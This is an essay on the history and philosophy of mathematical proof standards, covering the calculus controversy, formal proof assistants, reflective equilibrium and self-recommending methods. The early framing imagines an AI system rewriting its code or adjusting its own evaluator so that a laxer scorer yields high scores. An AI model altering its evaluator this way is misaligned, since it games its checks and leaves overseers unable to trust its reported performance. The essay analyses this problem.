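# How mathematicians revised their own standards of proof, and what this suggests for AI systems that revise theirs

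## Standards of correctness, revision and drift

A mathematical proof deduces a statement from things already accepted. Mathematicians have changed their standards for proofs several times. Euclid deduced geometry from a short list of starting principles, but some of his deductions relied on assumptions he never stated. In the late 17th century, Newton and Leibniz built calculus on infinitely small quantities without clearly defining them. Mathematicians such as Augustin-Louis Cauchy and Karl Weierstrass supplied precise definitions about 150 years later. By the early 1900s, mathematicians had agreed on a common set of axioms, and since the 1960s researchers have written software that checks proofs line by line. Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* (2026) traces this history and reports that more than 260,000 theorems have been verified in one such program, Lean.

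A community's standard of correctness is the set of rules and habits it uses to decide whether an argument counts as a proof. The mathematicians who made the changes just listed had only their existing standard for deciding whether a different one would be better. Nobody outside mathematics ruled on the changes.

Suppose an AI system can rewrite its own code, choose its own training data, or adjust its evaluator, which is the model, rubric or program that scores its outputs. It has only its current criterion for deciding whether the altered version is better. If the alteration changes that criterion, a high score from the new evaluator proves little, since a lax evaluator also gives high scores. A high score from the old evaluator shows only that the change looks good by a measure the system is about to discard. Mathematicians have faced the same problem for centuries and have left detailed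 records of what happened.

### One theorem, two proofs

The square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. The traditional proof starts by supposing that √2 = a/b, where a and b are whole numbers with no common factor above 1. Squaring gives a² = 2b², so a² is even, and therefore a is even. Let a = 2c. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c² and b is also even. But then 2 divides both a and b, which contradicts the supposition that they have no common factor above 1.

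Most readers rightly accept this proof, but it doesn't explain why a must be even if a² is (an odd number 2k + 1 has the square 4k² + 4k + 1, which is odd) or why every fraction can be put in lowest terms. In *The Seventeen Provers of the World*, the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk collected proofs of this theorem from 17 proof assistants, which are programs for writing and checking proofs of the kind described next. He gives the lack of detail as one reason why a computer could not simply read the textbook version and check it.

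A formal proof supplies the detail in a fixed logical language. Every line is an axiom (a statement accepted without proof), an assumption, an earlier theorem, or the result of applying a listed rule to earlier lines. A machine can then check each line without understanding the subject. The sketch below follows the outline in *Number Theory*, a chapter of a Lean textbook. Here m, n, k and x are natural numbers, and gcd(m, n) is the largest number that divides both m and n.

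| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gcd(m, n) = 1 | assumption (lowest terms) |
| 2 | m² = 2n² | assumption, to be refuted |
| 3 | 2 divides m² | line 2 |
| 4 | 2 divides m | line 3 and the lemma "if 2 divides x², then 2 divides x" |
| 5 | m = 2k for some k | line 4, definition of "divides" |
| 6 | 2(2k²) = 2n² | lines 2 and 5, algebra |
| 7 | 2k² = n² | line 6, cancelling 2 |
| 8 | 2 divides n | line 7 and the same lemma |
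| 9 | 2 divides gcd(m, n) | lines 4 and 8 |
| 10 | 2 divides 1 | lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | line 2 is false | line 10 is absurd |

Even this is only a sketch. "Algebra" in line 6 stands for several smaller steps, and the lemma needs its own proof, which relies on the fact that a prime dividing a product must divide one of the factors. In practice, a proof can cite a library of earlier results for much of this. *My First Lean 4 Proof* (2026), a blog post that rebuilds the same argument, proves the lemma in one line by citing a library theorem about primes. The table also proves something slightly different from the original claim, since it is about natural numbers and √2 does not appear in it. Deriving a statement about the real number √2 takes further work, as *Number Theory* warns.

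Rigor is the degree to which accepted rules justify every step of an argument. By that measure the table is more rigorous than the paragraph, although few people would call the paragraph unrigorous, and there is some disagreement about why.

### The standard view

*Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, 2022) compares two definitions of proof. Under the formal definition, a proof deduces consequences from given axioms by formal rules, while under the practical one it is "a sequence of arguments that convinces an educated reader". Mathematicians tend to endorse the formal definition but work by the practical one. They have good reason to, since formal proofs can be very long, as when Russell and Whitehead needed 379 pages to reach 1 + 1 = 2.

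*What Is Mathematical Rigor?* (Burgess and De Toffoli, 2022) states what philosophers call the standard view, that an argument is a rigorous proof if and only if one could in principle convert it into a formal derivation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts it more bluntly in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*. He says that when mathematicians call a theorem proved, they mean they agree that all the ideas for a machine-checkable proof are in place, and that only a lot of coding remains, which none of them ever intends to do.

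*Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, by the philosopher Yacin Hamami (2019), gives the most careful account of how anyone could know that a proof can be converted into a formal one without carrying out the conversion. It separates how mathematicians actually judge a proof from what the standard view requires of it. To judge a proof, a reader breaks each step into smaller ones until every piece matches a pattern of inference that she learned in training. An experienced reader recognizes "a² is even, so a is even" as one such pattern, while a beginner has to prove it. Formal logic plays no part in this. But mathematicians derived each learned pattern from simpler ones, so someone could unpack them all down to elementary logic. On this reading, the standard view amounts to the claim that any proof that passes ordinary judging could also be unpacked in this way.

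Critics have objected that formalizing a real proof is surprisingly difficult, and hardly the "routine" translation that the view's founders described. Hamami replies that "routine" meant mechanical, not easy, and a mechanical procedure can be extremely laborious. This answers only part of the objection because, as Burgess and De Toffoli acknowledge, turning a proof into a formal one often takes inventiveness as well as patience.

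History poses a more serious problem for the standard view, because Euclid's readers judged his proofs, mostly well, some two thousand years before anyone had defined a formal language. The philosopher Zoe Ashton makes this objection in *Rigor in Context* (2024), published in CSHPM Notes, a column of the Canadian Society for History and Philosophy of Mathematics. She proposes a social standard instead, by which a step is rigorous when it would convince an imagined audience of all reasonable people. Defenders of the standard view can answer that people may judge reliably without knowing what makes them reliable, and that modern logic can be applied to older proofs in hindsight. Burgess and De Toffoli point to a formal system that Avigad, Dean and Mumma built in 2009 for Euclid's *Elements*.

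But Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that logicians invented formal systems and adjusted them until existing proofs fit. If so, the success of the 2009 system reflects the skill of the logicians who built it, and doesn't show that convertibility made Euclid's arguments good.

To study how standards change, it is enough to say that convertibility into a formal proof describes the standard of the last eighty years or so fairly well. Earlier communities cannot have used it to choose between standards, because they did not have it. A historian who grades Cauchy by it can learn whether he was right, but not whether his successors had reasons he could have followed for demanding more of a proof.

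### New theorems, new methods, new standards

Three kinds of change often occur together in the history of mathematics, and only one of them is a change of standard. Hamami's account of mathematical training helps distinguish them. He represents a student by a pair (K, R), where K contains the statements she knows and R the patterns of inference she may use. She starts with K₀, the statements she accepts without proof, and R₀, the basic rules of logical reasoning.

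A new theorem enlarges K. For example, the argument above, with small changes, shows that the square root of any prime is irrational, and a student who has derived this may add it to what she knows.

A new method adds rules to R or uses the existing ones in an unfamiliar way. For example, a quite different proof that √2 is irrational counts factors of 2. If m² = 2n² for nonzero whole numbers m and n, then the prime 2 occurs an even number of times in the factorization of m² and an odd number of times in that of 2n². Since a number has only one factorization into primes, the two sides cannot be equal. Someone who has never seen this trick can check it with the rules she already has. She can also use those rules to check any pattern that she derives and then uses as a single step. However far she gets, she can trace everything back to K₀ and R₀.

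A new standard changes K₀, R₀, or the habits that govern how much an author may leave out. Suppose mathematicians began to accept a computer search as proof that √2 is irrational because it found no fraction with a denominator below a trillion whose square is 2. That search could not be unpacked into a derivation by the old rules. Standards can also tighten while the axioms stay the same. Yuri Matiyasevich, who co-wrote the paper by Bayer and colleagues, predicts that within 25 years mathematical journals will consider only papers with computer-checkable proofs. That would also be a new standard, since it would change which arguments count.

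In Hamami's model, the student cannot change her own starting point. She justifies everything she adds by what she already had. A community that changes its starting point cannot justify the change this way, so we have to ask what it relied on instead.

Mathematicians sometimes had reasons for changing their standards of proof. A change of standard is a revision if the community can defend it with reasons that users of the old standard can also weigh. It is drift if the standard changes without such reasons, often unnoticed. Either kind of change can make a standard looser or stricter, so a community may loosen its standard for good reasons or tighten it only because strictness is in fashion.

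Standards can also drift without anyone being careless. Habits about which gaps a proof may leave are the most vulnerable, because nobody writes them down. Authors leave out what they expect readers to fill in, and readers fill in less when they trust the author. The Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky, whom Burgess and De Toffoli quote, observed that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct. For this reason, they accepted some of his own incorrect arguments for a time. In this way, what a field's members accept could move steadily away from its official rules for years, even if the rules never changed.

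### Four working tests

It is hard to tell from a distance whether a community's reasons were good ones, but a revision ought to leave traces that drift would not. Four are worth looking for:

1. Old results survive the change, or someone can explain why they did not.
2. The new standard exposes errors that users of the old standard recognize as errors.
3. Checkers who work independently of one another agree.
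4. People record what depends on the new rule, so that they can undo the change.

These tests come from the historical cases, and neither mathematicians nor philosophers have agreed on them as a definition. A case that helped to suggest a test does not confirm that test by passing it.

The irrationality of √2 has survived every change of standard since the Pythagoreans. Other results have been lost, and in some cases the loss can be explained. In 1970 Noel Baker published a theorem about functions of a complex number. He claimed to prove that a function in a certain broad class can have at most one "completely invariant domain", a region that the function maps exactly onto itself both forwards and backwards. Bayer and colleagues recount how Rempe-Gillen found, about half a century later, that a key step in the proof was false, with the simple function eᶻ + z as a counterexample to that step.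 The theorem became an open question again. Although the cause was Baker's mistake and not a change of standard, this is a good model of an explained loss, because anyone trained in 1970 could have checked the counterexample and seen the problem.

The test of recognized errors requires the same thing when the standard does change. Weatherall and Wolfson suggest that Cauchy, Dirichlet and their contemporaries would have accepted later criticisms of their own work, though they call the idea somewhat speculative. By contrast, L. E. J. Brouwer and other early intuitionists demanded that a proof of existence show how to construct the thing in question. This demand rules out a great many ordinary proofs without identifying any theorem that other mathematicians would recognize as false. Weatherall and Wolfson say it never won wide acceptance because it would stop mathematicians from doing so much.

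Agreement among checkers counts for more the less they share. Wiedijk's 17 proof assistants do well here. Some rest on set theory and others on quite different logics, and he found it striking how little several of them had in common. An error in one system's kernel, the small core that has to accept every proof, would be unlikely to turn up in all the rest. (The agreement is a little looser than it sounds, since some of the systems had no real numbers and proved only the lemma about whole numbers.)

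Human agreement can be much weaker evidence than the number of people who agree would suggest. In 1932 John von Neumann published what he took to be a proof that no theory with hidden variables, quantities beyond the usual quantum description, could underlie quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann published an argument in 1935 that the proof was circular. According to Ashton, physicists and mathematicians ignored her, partly out of prejudice and perhaps partly because they wanted von Neumann to be right, and the proof remained accepted until John Bell raised the objection again in 1966. If most of those who accepted the proof were relying on von Neumann's reputation, their agreement added very little evidence beyond his own belief that it was correct.

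The aftermath of Baker's error shows why records are needed. Rempe-Gillen had to work out which later papers were affected. Some could be repaired by other methods, but the main results of others, a few of them 35 years old, became open questions again. Several authors had liked the flawed method so much that they had adapted and generalized it. Proof assistants make it far easier to track what depends on what. When someone changes a definition in Lean's library, proofs that used the old one may stop working, which is a nuisance, but the failures show what depended on it. *Convoluted Proof*, a project page that compares three Lean proofs of the irrationality of √2, lists whether each essentially needs the axiom of choice, a once disputed principle about making infinitely many selections at once. Only the most elaborate proof does. A mathematician who came to reject the axiom would know to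 discard that proof and could keep the theorem.

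## Can a standard justify its own replacement?

A skeptic can argue that mathematicians never had good reasons for changing their standard of proof, because nobody could have such a reason. The argument runs as follows:

1. Judging a standard takes a standard.
2. The only standard a community has to judge with is the one it already uses.
3. Anyone who applies a coherent standard consistently will rank it above its rivals.
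4. So nobody can use a standard to justify replacing it.

If this is right, every change of standard in the history of mathematics was drift, even the changes that turned out well. Cauchy's successors may have ended up with a better calculus, but no reason available to Cauchy could have led him to it.

It is hard to deny that judging requires a standard, or that people have to start from the one they have. The claim that a coherent standard always ranks highest by its own measure is less obvious, and the best argument for it comes from the study of forecasting.

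### Methods that rank themselves first

An inductive method is a systematic way of using evidence to decide how strongly to believe something. People can use such a method to estimate almost anything, including the accuracy of inductive methods. In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, David Lewis (1971) said that method A recommends method B if, according to estimates made with A, no method is more accurate than B. He called a method immodest if it recommends itself.

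Suppose someone draws ten marbles from a jar of red and blue ones, putting each back, and seven are red. Three methods give different forecasts for the next draw. The first uses the sample alone and puts the chance of red at 0.7. The second, more cautious, adds ten imaginary draws, five of each color, and gets 12 out of 20, or 0.6. The third ignores the sample and gives 0.5. Red counts as 1 and blue as 0, and the penalty for a forecast is the square of the difference between it and the result.

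By the cautious method, the forecast of 0.7 has a 0.6 chance of missing by 0.3 and a 0.4 chance of missing by 0.7. Its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.25. The cautious method's own forecast does slightly better, at 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The same sum for every pairing gives this table, where lower is better:

| Method used to estimate the penalty | Forecast 0.7 | Forecast 0.6 | Forecast 0.5 |
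|---|---|---|---|
| Sample alone (0.7) | **0.21** | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Sample plus ten imaginary draws (0.6) | 0.25 | **0.24** | 0.25 |
| Ignore the sample (0.5) | 0.29 | 0.26 | **0.25** |

Each method comes out best by its own estimate, whatever probability it assigns to red. If a method puts the chance of red at p, the expected penalty for a forecast of q is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. Lewis compared the situation to a newsstand where every consumer magazine publishes a ranking of consumer magazines. A shopper could not use the rankings to choose a magazine without first deciding whose ranking to trust.

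In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Adam Elga (2010) imagined *Consumer Reports* rating itself the best consumer magazine. A reader might complain of favoritism, but Elga thought the complaint had no force. If the magazine recommended one toaster and also told readers to trust a rival that recommended a different one, nobody could follow all of its advice. He concluded that no method can coherently recommend a competitor over itself. He used this to argue against the view that people should always move toward the opinion of a well-informed advisor who disagrees with them. If such an advisor rejects that view, the view requires its followers to move away from it. Elga proposed giving ground on many subjects but not on how to handle disagreement.

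The skeptic needs more than this, partly because the table depends on squaring the errors. If the penalty is instead the size of the error, the cautious method assigns an expected penalty of 0.48 to its own forecast and 0.46 to the bolder forecast of 0.7, so it recommends a rival. Lewis found something similar in a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had devised, which add imaginary observations to a sample as the cautious method does here. Carnap's measure averages squared errors over many possible samples. By that measure, exactly one method in the family is immodest on any given evidence, and all the others recommend a rival. But if the sample is empty or all of one kind, the immodest method is the one that adds no imaginary observations. After seeing a single red marble, its user would be certain that the next marble is red. Lewis took this as a reason to look for a different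 measure of accuracy or a wider range of methods. Critics soon replied that a repaired measure, which disregards circumstances the evidence has already ruled out, makes every method in the family immodest.

Lewis also said that when a method recommends a rival, its users should switch to the rival. He thought immodesty necessary for *stable* trust, and he noted that a method can be immodest on today's evidence and not on tomorrow's. So a method can give its users a reason to leave it, though they can't go on fully trusting it afterwards. Elga's toaster example shows that nobody can follow two conflicting guides at once, but a subscriber who reads in one magazine that another is better can still cancel her subscription.

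Ranking first by its own measure is a poor recommendation in any case. Lewis borrowed the example of a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to learn whether crystal balls are reliable, and saw the answer "Yes". (Formal systems for arithmetic can't even manage this much. By Löb's theorem, a consistent one cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.)

A standard of proof also differs from a forecasting method because it sorts arguments into proofs and non-proofs and doesn't by itself score other standards. To rank standards, mathematicians need an aim, such as avoiding false theorems, and a standard can fail that aim by its own rules. If proofs of two contradictory statements both pass, users of the standard have a reason to change it that doesn't depend on a rival standard. A skeptic could set this case aside because the premise covers only coherent standards, but real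 standards may seldom be coherent. The philosopher Elijah Millgram observes in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* that well worked-out and systematic positions are rare, and that people sometimes argue their way out of their own norms. For example, someone trained in intellectual honesty may end up applying it to the question of why it is good.

### Rules that nobody can learn by being told

People with a good reason to change a rule might still be unable to act on that reason. Saul Kripke raised this difficulty in lectures in 1974, which were published in 2024 as *The Question of Logic*. He was arguing against W. V. O. Quine's view that people can revise logic as they revise physics, and against Hilary Putnam's proposal to revise logic to accommodate quantum mechanics.

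Kripke imagined a man who cannot reason by universal instantiation, the rule that takes us from "all ravens are black" to "this raven is black". The man believes that all ravens are black and that there is a raven in a dark room, but he has no idea what color that raven is. We tell him that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and he believes us. But what we have told him is itself a universal statement. To apply it to his belief about ravens, he has to go from a general claim to an instance, which he can't do.

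Romina Padró, who now publishes as Romina Birman, named this the adoption problem. In *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic*, she defines adopting a rule as accepting it and, as a result, starting to reason by it. She argues that, for certain basic rules, adoption is unnecessary for people who already reason by the rule and impossible for everyone else.

Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, distinguish the adoption problem from the worry that nobody can work out which logic is correct without assuming one, which is close to the circularity argument. Someone who had correctly identified the better logic and only needed to start using it would still face the adoption problem.

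One way out is to deny that accepting a rule must be enough, by itself, to make someone reason with it. Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, compare inferring to high jumping. An athlete reads a description of the Fosbury Flop, a backwards jumping technique, decides that it is better than what she does now, and practices until she no longer thinks about the instructions. Padró does not count this kind of training as adoption. Devitt and Roberts answer that by her criterion nobody could learn any skill from instructions, including touch typing and chess. Their account suits mathematics well, since students pick up most of their patterns of inference by practice. But it changes the question from whether accepting a rule is enough to whether accepting it gives someone a good reason to train.

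Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021), in *How to Adopt a Logic*, point out that most serious proposals for changing logic remove a rule. Intuitionists, for example, dropped the law of excluded middle, by which either a statement or its negation holds. A person can stop using a rule without learning a new one. Many rules can also be added without difficulty. Someone who lacks the rule "if this thing is white, then something is white" can learn it from a general statement, provided she can already fit particular cases into a general pattern and infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". Cohnitz and Nicolai argue that anyone who speaks a language has the first ability, since speakers constantly put familiar words into new sentences.

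The adoption problem therefore limits which standards people can change deliberately, but it doesn't rule out the changes that mathematicians have actually fought over. Everyone who argued about infinitely small quantities could apply a general statement to a particular case. But the problem does suggest that a community may have acquired its most basic rules without weighing any reasons for them. Boghossian and Wright (2024) explain in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic* that the puzzle concerns people who consider a stated rule, accept it and then follow it. There is no similar puzzle about a community that slips into a way of inferring without thinking about it, so a community can drift into rules that it perhaps could not adopt deliberately.

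### Repairing a standard from inside

In *The New Riddle of Induction*, Nelson Goodman (1955) argued that a rule of deduction is justified if it fits the particular inferences people accept, and that a particular inference is justified if it fits the rules. When the two clash, people can amend the rule or give up the inference. Goodman admitted that this "looks flagrantly circular" but thought the circle was virtuous, because agreement between rules and inferences is the only justification either needs. John Rawls later called this agreement reflective equilibrium.

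Suppose a mathematician proposes the rule that whatever holds for the first million positive whole numbers holds for all of them. The first million are all smaller than a million and one, so the rule implies that every positive whole number is smaller than a million and one. Nobody will accept that, so mathematicians have to drop the rule, even if it had seemed sensible and had given correct results until then. People can also give up a particular judgment to keep a rule. Goodman compares this to defining a word. People want a definition of "fish" to fit most of what they already call fish, but they accept one that excludes whales, even if they used to call whales fish.

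In Goodman's account, a community has both general rules and many verdicts on particular arguments, and it can use either to correct the other. This undermines the premise that it has only one standard to judge with.

A set of rules and verdicts can be consistent and still be wrong. Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, gives the example of gamblers who think a seven becomes more likely with every throw of the dice that fails to produce one. With two fair dice, the chance of a seven is one in six on every throw. Stich suspects that many of these gamblers would endorse their rule after careful reflection, and notes that some 19th-century logic textbooks endorsed versions of it.

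A defender of Goodman's account can ask for more than agreement between rules and verdicts. The defender can require the gambler's rule to fit his other beliefs too, including that dice have no memory, or can count only the equilibrium that experts reach, as Stich himself once proposed with the psychologist Richard Nisbett. Bringing in other beliefs seems better for mathematics, because a field trains its own experts, and if its standard has slipped, their judgment probably has too. Goodman explains how people can change a standard without an outside judge, but his account gives no way to tell revision from drift.

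The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea. They stand on some planks while they replace others, and any plank can eventually be replaced. On this picture, the skeptic wrongly treats a standard as a single thing that must be used to evaluate all of itself at once. Zovko and Renić (2024), in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor*, object that shipbuilders can replace a ship's planks only in dock. The objection matters because people may need certain planks for every repair, and universal instantiation looks like one of them. Neurath's image also gives no guidance about which plank to replace next, so people could revise their standards conscientiously for decades and end up with worse ones.

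### Reasons from the rest of mathematics

Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* (1963–64) examines what makes mathematicians revise a particular part of what they accept. Its main example is Euler's formula for polyhedra, which says that the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Cauchy's proof removes one face, stretches the remaining surface flat, cuts it into triangles and takes these away one at a time, keeping track of the total. But the formula fails for a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, which has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, because 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

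Lakatos described several ways to respond. Mathematicians can declare that the hollow cube isn't a proper polyhedron, which he called monster-barring. They can restrict the theorem to a class of solids that seems safe, such as those without dents or holes. Or they can go back through the proof to find where it fails. Here it fails at the first step, because removing an outer face still leaves the surface in two separate pieces, which can't be stretched into one flat sheet. The proof had relied on a hidden assumption about the surface. Lakatos preferred to write such assumptions into the theorem. He explained the origin of uniform convergence, a stricter condition on infinite sums, in much the same way.

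This is a problem for the premise that people who apply a standard consistently will always rank it first. Euler's defenders could see just by counting that a proof they had accepted was faulty. But the count doesn't settle what to change, and changing a definition does not by itself change the standard of proof. Mathematicians need a further reason to move from "this proof hid an assumption" to "from now on, proofs must state assumptions of this kind".

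In *The Nature of Mathematical Knowledge* (1983), Philip Kitcher looked for that further reason in the rest of what mathematicians do. He divided a mathematical practice into its language, the statements its members accept, the forms of reasoning they accept, the questions they think important, and their general views about mathematics, including what a proof should be. A community with all five has more possible reasons to change its standards than Hamami's model student, who has only statements and rules of inference. If its members can't answer an important question because nobody understands a method well enough, that question gives them a reason to make the method more rigorous. Kitcher thought it could also be reasonable to leave an obscure method alone while it still produced answers. He traced the whole chain of such transitions back to simple experiences of grouping and counting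 objects.

Like Goodman, Kitcher holds that a community can judge by more than its current standard of proof. But his account leaves unclear how much certainty a community should give up to get answers. Loosening a standard produces more answers, at least for a while, so a field that looked only at how many answers it produced might approve a change it later had to undo.

Larry Laudan made a broader version of the same argument in *Science and Values* (1984). He held that aims, methods and results all constrain one another, and rejected the view that scientists can use methods to settle disputes about facts, and aims to settle disputes about methods, but have nothing to settle disputes about aims. Facts can change a method. For example, when medical researchers learned that patients often improve because they expect to, they stopped telling patients whether they were getting the real drug.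 Facts can also change an aim by showing that it is out of reach. This happened in mathematics when Kurt Gödel's theorems of 1931 convinced most mathematicians that it was impossible to achieve David Hilbert's aim of proving mathematics free of contradiction by elementary means.

Laudan holds that no standard is beyond criticism, even at the top level. The drawback is that a long series of sensible adjustments could lead almost anywhere. He accepts that progress is always relative to some set of aims, and that people looking back usually judge it by their own.

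In *Dynamics of Reason* (2001), Michael Friedman wanted reasons that people on both sides of a change could understand. His main case was the move from Newton's physics to Einstein's. Physicists who accept Einstein's theory can recover Newton's laws from it as a good approximation, but that is a reason only for them. Friedman also required that people trained in the old theory could come to see the new one as a serious possibility, by steps that began from ideas they already had. He found such steps in the 19th-century debate over whether the geometry of space is a matter of experience or convention. Hermann von Helmholtz and Henri Poincaré had argued about this in terms any Newtonian could follow, and Einstein built on their arguments.

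Friedman therefore thinks the skeptic is wrong, because a community that is changing its standard can draw on the debate about the old standard as well as on the old standard itself. But people can understand a reason without finding it convincing. Many mathematicians understood why Brouwer objected to their existence proofs and kept using such proofs anyway.

### When the winners do the judging

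Thomas Kuhn gave the skeptic another argument in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The camp that wins a scientific revolution will almost certainly describe the result as progress. It also writes the textbooks and trains the students. Perhaps modern mathematicians think Weierstrass improved on Cauchy only because they learned analysis from Weierstrass's successors.

Verdicts that the losing side had to reach by its own rules justify a change of standard better than the present standard's success does, because people judge that success by the present standard. Looking for such verdicts combines Friedman's requirement with the kind of evidence Lakatos collected. For example, anyone who counts the corners, edges and faces of the hollow cube gets 16, 24 and 12, however they define a polyhedron. A historian can then find out how the formula's defenders responded to the count. Because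 they had something to lose, any admission they made is much stronger evidence than praise from the winning side.

It also matters whether a change makes the standard stricter or looser. If mathematicians only remove permitted steps, every proof that passes the new standard also passes the old one. Someone who prefers the old standard can then accept every theorem proved under the new one without trusting the new standard. They can object only to the loss of some theorems, which both sides can list. If mathematicians add permitted steps, some new proofs will fail the old standard, so that person needs a separate reason to believe the results. The best reason would be an argument that meets the old standard and shows that the new steps will not lead to error.

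This reply has limits. The winners also decide which papers stay in print, and people who left a field in disgust may have left few records of why. Sometimes the two sides also agree about the facts but disagree about how much they matter. Brouwer and his opponents could largely agree on which proofs his standard would rule out. His opponents thought the loss would be ruinous, while Brouwer thought nobody had ever properly proved those theorems. Counting the lost proofs could not settle that dispute, and most mathematicians arguably judged it by their own standard.

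## Keeping theorems while replacing proofs: the calculus

In the 19th century, mathematicians replaced the proofs underlying calculus but kept almost all of its theorems. The old proofs depended on a step that critics had attacked for more than a century.

To find how fast x² grows, Newton let x increase by a small amount o. Then x² increases by (x + o)² − x² = 2xo + o². Dividing by o gives 2x + o, the growth of x² per unit of growth in x. Newton then let o vanish, which leaves 2x, the derivative of x². But he could divide by o only if it was not zero, and 2x + o equals 2x only if o is zero.

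The philosopher and clergyman George Berkeley attacked this step in *The Analyst* (1734), using a general power of x. He argued that anyone who drops the supposition that o is not zero must also drop whatever they derived from it. If o is zero from the start, x² doesn't increase and there is nothing to divide. Berkeley addressed the book to a mathematician whom he accused of leading people away from religion, and he remarked that theologians would never be allowed such an argument.

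Berkeley also held Newton to Newton's own standard that mathematicians must not neglect even the smallest errors. When the sides A and B of a rectangle grow by a and b, the area grows by aB + bA + ab, but Newton's rule gives only aB + bA. Newton eliminated ab by measuring the growth from half an increment below A and B to half an increment above them. Berkeley replied that this measures a different increase from the one in question.

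Berkeley accepted the results of the calculus but thought they came out right because two errors cancelled. On the curve y = x², for example, the tangent at x = 1 meets the horizontal axis 0.5 to the left of x = 1. A line through the curve's points at x = 1 and x = 1.1 meets the axis only 0.476 to the left. Berkeley said that mathematicians first treat the second line as the tangent, which makes the distance too small, and then make a second error by discarding the increment of 0.1, which adds the same amount back. This is true but explains little, since both errors equal the gap between 0.476 and 0.5. For another parabola, he showed that the errors were equal by using a theorem of the Greek geometer Apollonius. That was a real check by an older standard, but mathematicians could use it only for curves that the Greeks had studied.

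### Why they carried on

The simplest reason for ignoring Berkeley was that calculus worked. Leonhard Euler, the most productive mathematician of the 18th century, found a series for the cosine by a method that would fail a student today. He started from the identity (cos z + i sin z)ⁿ = cos nz + i sin nz, where i is the square root of −1, and expanded the left side. He then took z to be infinitely small and n infinitely large, so that he could replace cos z by 1, sin z by z, and n(n − 1) by n². Writing v for nz, he obtained

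cos v = 1 − v²/2! + v⁴/4! − …

Five terms of the cosine series give 0.54030 for the cosine of 1, which is correct to five places. Anyone with a table of cosines could check such results. Berkeley's answer was that people who judge principles by their conclusions are doing induction and should stop claiming to prove anything. He also suspected that Newton's followers, partly out of deference to Newton, had come to mistake a useful rule for a proven truth, which would mean their standard of proof had drifted.

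Many 18th-century thinkers also distrusted rigor. The historian Joan Richards, whose work Richard Stout describes in *Is Mathematical Truth Time Dependent?* (2019), says Jean d'Alembert thought that too much rigor made mathematics unintelligible.

Niels Henrik Abel, one of the fiercest critics of the old methods, wondered why they had so rarely led to false results. According to Sørensen's *The Mathematics of Niels Henrik Abel* (2010), his answer was that mathematicians had until recently worked almost entirely with power series (infinite sums of multiples of 1, x, x², x³ and so on), for which the usual methods are safe. The methods began to fail when Joseph Fourier and others took up infinite sums of sines and cosines, which Fourier used to study heat. Abel's explanation is better than Berkeley's because it also predicts where the errors will appear. It implies that the methods had succeeded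 for a century because they were used almost entirely on one kind of problem.

### Why the standard changed

Grabiner (1974), in *Is Mathematical Truth Time-Dependent?*, argues that the change was a revolution in what mathematicians valued. In Stout's summary, she points to changes in their jobs and doubts that they were mainly trying to prevent errors, unify results or answer critics such as Berkeley. Royal courts had supported many leading mathematicians in the 18th century, but by its end such positions were disappearing and mathematicians had to teach. Joseph-Louis Lagrange, Cauchy, Weierstrass and Richard Dedekind all began their work on foundations in lecture courses.

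Students have not yet learned to trust a method, so a teacher has to justify it by things they already accept, which is close to what a revision requires. But teaching explains the timing better than it explains Cauchy's choice of standard. *Stuck in the Middle* (Barany, 2013) describes Cauchy as a teacher who ran over time, ignored the pleas of colleagues whose courses depended on his, and drew complaints that his methods were cumbersome. Abel's letters of 1826 also suggest that he worried more about paradoxes than about students.

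Cauchy defended his changes by appealing to an old standard, the rigor of Euclid's geometry, which his opponents respected even if they found it tedious. In his textbook *Cours d'analyse* (1821), he promised that rigor and rejected arguments from "the generality of algebra". Katz (2021), in *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours*, explains that this phrase covered two habits of Euler and Lagrange. They calculated with series that have no finite sum and assumed that rules for real numbers also hold for complex ones.

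Cauchy also used tools that mathematicians already had. Suppose a continuous function is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other. Mathematicians approximated a root, a point where the function is zero, by dividing the interval into equal parts, picking a part where the sign changes, and dividing that again. Cauchy turned this method into a proof that a root exists, since the ends of the chosen parts close in on a single point. But his standard was still some way from the modern one. Barany points out that Cauchy put this proof in an appendix. In the main text, Cauchy proved the more general theorem by observing that an unbroken curve can't get from one side of a straight line to the other without crossing it.

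### The derivative without a vanishing increment

The modern definition of a limit, which mathematicians associate mainly with Weierstrass, uses only ordinary numbers. A quantity q(h) has the limit L as h approaches 0 if, for every number ε > 0, there is a number δ > 0 such that |q(h) − L| < ε whenever 0 < |h| < δ. In other words, however small ε is, q(h) is within ε of L for all nonzero h close enough to 0.

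For x², the growth per unit is ((x + h)² − x²)/h = 2x + h, as before. This differs from 2x by h. So for any ε we can choose δ = ε, and whenever h is nonzero and smaller in size than δ, the difference is smaller than ε. The limit is therefore 2x. For example, the growth per unit is within 0.001 of 2x whenever h is nonzero and within 0.001 of zero.

The algebra is Newton's, but h is never zero. The derivative is the number the ratios approach, and the definition doesn't require any ratio to equal it. This answers Berkeley's objection in terms he could have followed, since the proof needs only inequalities between finite numbers. Grabiner notes that 18th-century mathematicians had already developed the necessary skill with inequalities in their work on approximation.

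### Cauchy's theorem and Abel's exception

The new standard supplied better proofs of things everyone believed, and it also led mathematicians to a mistake in Cauchy's own textbook. Without that discovery, a skeptic could have called the new standard a matter of taste.

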